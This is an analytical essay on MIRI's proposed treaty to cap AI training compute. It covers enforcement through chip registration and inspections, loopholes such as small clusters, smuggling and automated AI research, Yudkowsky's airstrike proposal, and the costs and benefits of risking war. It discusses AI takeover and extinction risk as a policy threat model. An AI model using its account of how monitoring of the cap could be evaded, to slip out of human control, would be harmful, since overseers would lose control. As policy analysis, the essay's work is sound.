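MIRI designed the research ban for people, who can be interviewed and most of whom want to work legally. But by late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. MIRI cited anecdotal evidence that AI was beginning to speed up development inside AI companies. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing the creation of superintelligence much by themselves, but that judgement now looks dated.

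Scher and colleagues would extend the controls to inference if a model could substantially automate AI development, because such a model could find more efficient algorithms that offset the limits on hardware. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on only a few. A cluster that small could fall below the 16-chip limit and so go unmonitored. An automated researcher running on it could look for better algorithms and test them in training runs under 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval.

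Strong open-weight models make this worse, because anyone can download them. Barnett puts the weights of the largest at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. No government could show its rivals that it had deleted every copy. So if a developer released the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself, even the day before an agreement took effect, inspectors would have to look for it on small clusters everywhere.

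A shortage of compute might still slow automated researchers down, because they too would need large experiments to find out which methods work at scale, and the cap would prevent those. Ho leans against a runaway acceleration for a similar reason, though he thinks better training data might get around the bottleneck. He still gives something like a 15 percent chance that, once AI research is automated, efficiency would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. The cap would then have to fall in twelve months from 10^24 FLOP to 10^19, which one H100 can perform in under three hours. Ho was not considering a world with a cap, where the chance should be lower, but no council could keep up with improvement that fast.

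Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot unlearn a method, and he thinks the same is true of developing a dangerous model. He therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. If today's best models can already do that, a cap on training would no longer be enough, however quickly governments lowered it.

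## Could the limit be enforced, and would it be worth the risk?

Governments could not enforce any cap without knowing where the chips are. Under the MIRI agreement, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, register it and house it in a facility open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, with inspectors on site, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

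### Finding the chips

Larger clusters are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need about 70 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the power lines and detect the waste heat. Intelligence services could probably also find sites with around 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They call the 16-chip threshold "likely to be challenging", and chose it partly because a lower one would be even harder.

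Their appendix on the search is more patient than the 120-day rule in the agreement itself, and allows two years for the smallest clusters.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed | Some of the more useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours | Satellites, sales records |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | Satellites, sales records |
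| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Sales records, interviews with builders and technicians |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Inspections, compensation for owners, sting operations |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Compensation for owners, watching the black market |
| 1 | Never | 32 years | None expected |

For clusters of 16 to 10,000 chips, the registration deadline is close to the time the owner would need to reach the Strict Threshold, so an owner who ignored the ban from the first day would not get far past the threshold before having to register. The lower limit on post-training is less protected, since 100 chips could pass 10^23 FLOP in 12 days. The bottom row is a problem for a falling cap, because the chip limit may eventually have to fall to a single H100, and MIRI does not expect anyone to register single H100s.

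Smuggled chips are another gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Just 1,000 of them would be enough to reach the Strict Threshold in about a month. Official sales records may not show where these chips ended up, so investigators would have to infiltrate smuggling networks, watch repair shops and rely on informers. Member countries would offer the informers asylum.

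A government hiding its own project would be harder to catch than a smuggler. Suppose it hid 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest site that intelligence services could probably find. At 40 percent of full speed, the chips would pass the cap of 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need about four years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. Setting the cap so low therefore has a real advantage, because a secret project that broke it could still take years to catch up with existing models, though better algorithms would shorten that time.

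Inspectors would also have to know what the registered chips were doing. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can prevent training while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the jobs an operator had declared. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls secure enough for remote monitoring.

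A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve it, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. This is a serious weakness, because those two countries are the most able to run a large secret project. The authors expect both to rely on their own spies and satellites as well, as the superpowers did under Cold War arms treaties.

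### From the airstrike sentence to "Protective Actions"

In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

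Yudkowsky proposed that states bomb data centres only to enforce an agreement once it was in place, and only after other means had failed. He did not call for anyone to use nuclear weapons. Some critics misread him as calling for immediate bombing, or even nuclear attacks on data centres. But he did ask governments to accept a higher risk of nuclear war, and critics who objected to that read him correctly.

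A month before the essay, Yudkowsky explained that by "violence" he meant individuals initiating force. He did not object to police, or to military action against laboratories that broke an international ban on making more dangerous pathogens. After the essay appeared, he argued that a government prepared to strike a data centre, even a Russian one, would be safer if it stated in advance what would trigger the strike.

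*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* develops this argument. Yudkowsky cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's politely worded warnings for a willingness to give way. Force is lawful in his sense when people can predict it and avoid it, in this case by not building the data centre. A private attack on one company has neither quality. (A commenter objected that states can also use force capriciously. Yudkowsky's description is of a well-functioning state, and he says that not all countries are like that.)

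In the same essay, he calls the taboo against the first use of nuclear weapons one of the great triumphs of the period since 1945, and says that a conventional missile would be enough to destroy any data centre. His test case is North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats warn that the site would be destroyed with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, but he accepts that risk, as he did in 2023.

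MIRI's draft treaty turns Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes into a legal procedure called "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate.

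These restraints are sensible, but the agreement treats any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence. A million-dollar run just over 10^24 FLOP could therefore be grounds for military action, provided the action was necessary and proportionate. The promise not to retaliate also would not bind a country outside the agreement, which is the kind of country Yudkowsky had in mind.

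Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states will use force to stop a technology they fear. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if the target had nuclear weapons, since Iran had none.

### When would enforcement be worth the risk of war?

Critics of the TIME essay compared the risk it would reduce with the risk it would add. Enforcement passes this test if:

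p × e > w × h

Here p is the chance of extinction without a cap, e is the share of that chance the cap would remove, w is the added chance of nuclear war, and h is the harm of such a war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. The table sets h at one half, roughly a war that kills half of humanity, and shows the largest w that would be worth accepting.

| Share of the extinction risk removed (e) | If extinction is 99% likely without a cap | If extinction is 10% likely without a cap |
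|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.2% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99 percent should accept an almost certain nuclear war in exchange for a cap that halves the danger, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should accept at most a 10 percent chance of war. The same policy can therefore look obvious to Yudkowsky and reckless to others who also take the danger seriously.

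The cap's effectiveness matters as much as the estimated chance of extinction, because the two are multiplied together. Someone who puts that chance at 99 percent and thinks the cap would remove a hundredth of the risk expects about the same reduction in risk as someone who puts it at 10 percent and thinks the cap would remove a tenth. Hidden clusters and better algorithms would both make the cap less effective. So would wasted time, since a twenty-year delay in building superintelligence prevents extinction only if people learn to build it safely in those years or decide never to build it.

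The other two quantities are just as uncertain. People who care mainly about future generations would set h well below one half and accept a greater risk of war, because survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild. The agreement could also add little risk of war if it calmed a dangerous AI race. Scher and colleagues list wars among the risks of continued AI development, since new capabilities could undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt a country to strike first.

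Whether the limit could be enforced, and at what risk, depends largely on which countries join. Yudkowsky proposed a coalition of the major powers in which China would help enforce the limit, though many critics in 2023 imagined the United States bombing Chinese data centres. If the coalition held, its most likely targets would be weaker countries. But it might not hold. A member may leave the MIRI agreement with a year's notice, though it must surrender or disable its large clusters and remains open to Protective Actions afterwards. If China or the United States left and kept its chips, the others would face the confrontation the critics feared.

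One illegal run slightly above the cap would almost certainly not end the world, so the danger of that run alone could not justify bombing the data center. Defenders of a strike have to argue that tolerating one breach would invite more, until the limit no longer constrained anyone.

### Does the case need near-certain doom?

Several reviewers of the 2025 book would put p far below 99 percent, or think the book gives no good reason for any particular value. Reason called the book's thesis an extraordinary claim supported by thought experiments and unexamined premises instead of extraordinary evidence. Collier found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, with examples that don't quite make sense. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats whether the central claim is correct as the only question that matters.

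That is a fair test of the book but too strict for the compute limit, which a much smaller danger might justify. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be enough. They point out that regulators of nuclear power and other industries demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents, drawn from leading AI conferences, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey shows that one can reject Yudkowsky's near-certainty without dismissing the risk, although a survey of opinion can't show that the danger is real.

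MacAskill offered 1 to 40 percent as an illustrative range for the risk of an AI takeover, and has put his own estimate at 1 to 10 percent. He wrote that a person could logically believe that the risk was 10 percent and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but that he knew nobody who held that view. Scher and colleagues say that a 10 percent risk would be enough, but they don't say that they believe the risk is 10 percent, so they are not quite a counterexample.

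The main disagreement is over alternatives. MacAskill favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which many technical and political measures each reduce the risk a little. He considers a worldwide halt extremely unlikely. He argues that a badly designed halt could do harm by stopping the leading companies while others caught up, leaving more competitors in the race when it resumed. He also thinks that demanding a halt distracts from measures that could succeed. He recalled failing to interest a potential donor, rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety, who thought that "AI safety" meant stopping AI and considered the idea stupid. MacAskill guessed that the TIME essay was a large part of the reason.

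A commenter replied that MacAskill had not explained how a collection of small measures would add up to several decades of delay, or to a superintelligence that didn't kill everyone. The objection is strong if the risk is near 99 percent, because modest reductions would leave nearly all of it in place, but it is weaker if the risk is 10 percent. If less drastic measures cut that risk to 5 percent, a cap that halved the remaining risk would remove 2.5 percentage points instead of 5, and would justify only half as much risk of war. The 10 percent argument shows that governments should do a great deal, but it supports this limit only if less drastic measures would leave much of the danger in place.

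### Would the United States and China both hold back?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. An American president would therefore give up a lead in exchange for promises that spies and inspectors might not be able to confirm China was keeping.

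Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, questions the assumption that each country would race whatever the other did. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if your rival does, so you have good reason to race if you expect the rival to race. But if neither country rushes, the risk falls to 10 percent. Racing when you expect the rival to wait would therefore add 40 percentage points to the risk, and the benefits of winning may not be worth that.

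Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, so a trustworthy inspection system could matter more than threats. Carlsmith made up the percentages to illustrate the structure, and he warns that the structure breaks down if one leader does not believe in the danger, because that leader would race anyway. An agreement therefore requires the US and Chinese governments to share at least some of Yudkowsky's fear and to want a treaty.

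Carlsmith supports building the ability to restrain AI, but he thinks some attempts to use it could do more harm than good. Democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states, and a clumsy policy could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress delayed by the limit could also arrive all at once, before society had time to adapt. He also sees a difficulty after the halt, because an international body judging when a new model is safe enough to train may need to see the algorithms, and countries may not want to share them with their rivals.

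### Would enforcement give governments too much power?

Carlsmith's main worries are losing ground to authoritarian states and the tendency of international restraint to concentrate power. Governments would know where all the large clusters were, decide who could train what, and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. They suggest that a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history.

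This reply is aimed at people more optimistic than MIRI, since it assumes that someone could control a superintelligence. It doesn't show that the proposed safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and shared control between countries, would survive for decades. Under the MIRI agreement, the American and Chinese governments would initially share control.

Yudkowsky responds to the charge that the limit would be tyrannical by pointing to the history of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. Governments then slowed its spread for decades without making ordinary people obey the International Atomic Energy Agency every day. He writes that, for nearly everyone, a ban on smuggling chips to build a superintelligence would add very little to what they are already forbidden to do.

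The nuclear precedent is good evidence that strict controls can coexist with ordinary freedoms, but weaker evidence that they would work well enough for AI. The world survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring nuclear weapons, but Yudkowsky thinks it would not survive one failure with superintelligence. An agency that had to prevent every failure would have reason to keep asking for more intrusive powers, especially if better algorithms made smaller computers dangerous.

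### Could governments wait, or stop only briefly?

A government could avoid many of these drawbacks by waiting for clearer evidence of danger. But it is difficult to predict when a model will become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues point out that delay also makes enforcement harder. More chips would be in circulation, and countries that had come to see AI as a military asset might have built secret facilities. Barnett argues that governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it.

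A short pause would sacrifice less than a halt lasting decades, and Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that can last longer because nobody knows how long the safety research will take, and leaders could always end it early. AI systems might shorten the wait by doing some of that research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He considers automated safety research extremely worthwhile and rejects the view that the field should give up technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint.

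There is more agreement about preparation. Barnett recommends steps that sacrifice relatively little now and would let governments restrain AI later. Carlsmith also wants governments to be able to slow AI development before they decide how much to slow it. In the earlier calculation, preparation adds little risk of war and could make any later cap more effective. However, it does not address Yudkowsky's worry that the decision to stop would come too late.

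### How much political support is there?

Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. They therefore describe a gradual route that begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and early work on tracking chips. Later, officials would set up secure communication lines and notify each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come only after that. Each step is modest by arms-control standards, but the whole sequence could take years, and MIRI thinks there may not be enough time.

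In April 2026, Yudkowsky wrote that some politicians were more sensible than he had once expected, citing the backers of the national data-centre ban who had added export controls to it. He also says surveys seem to show that most people think superintelligence is a terrible idea. But a ban on new data centres would leave existing ones running, with no limit on what their owners could train.
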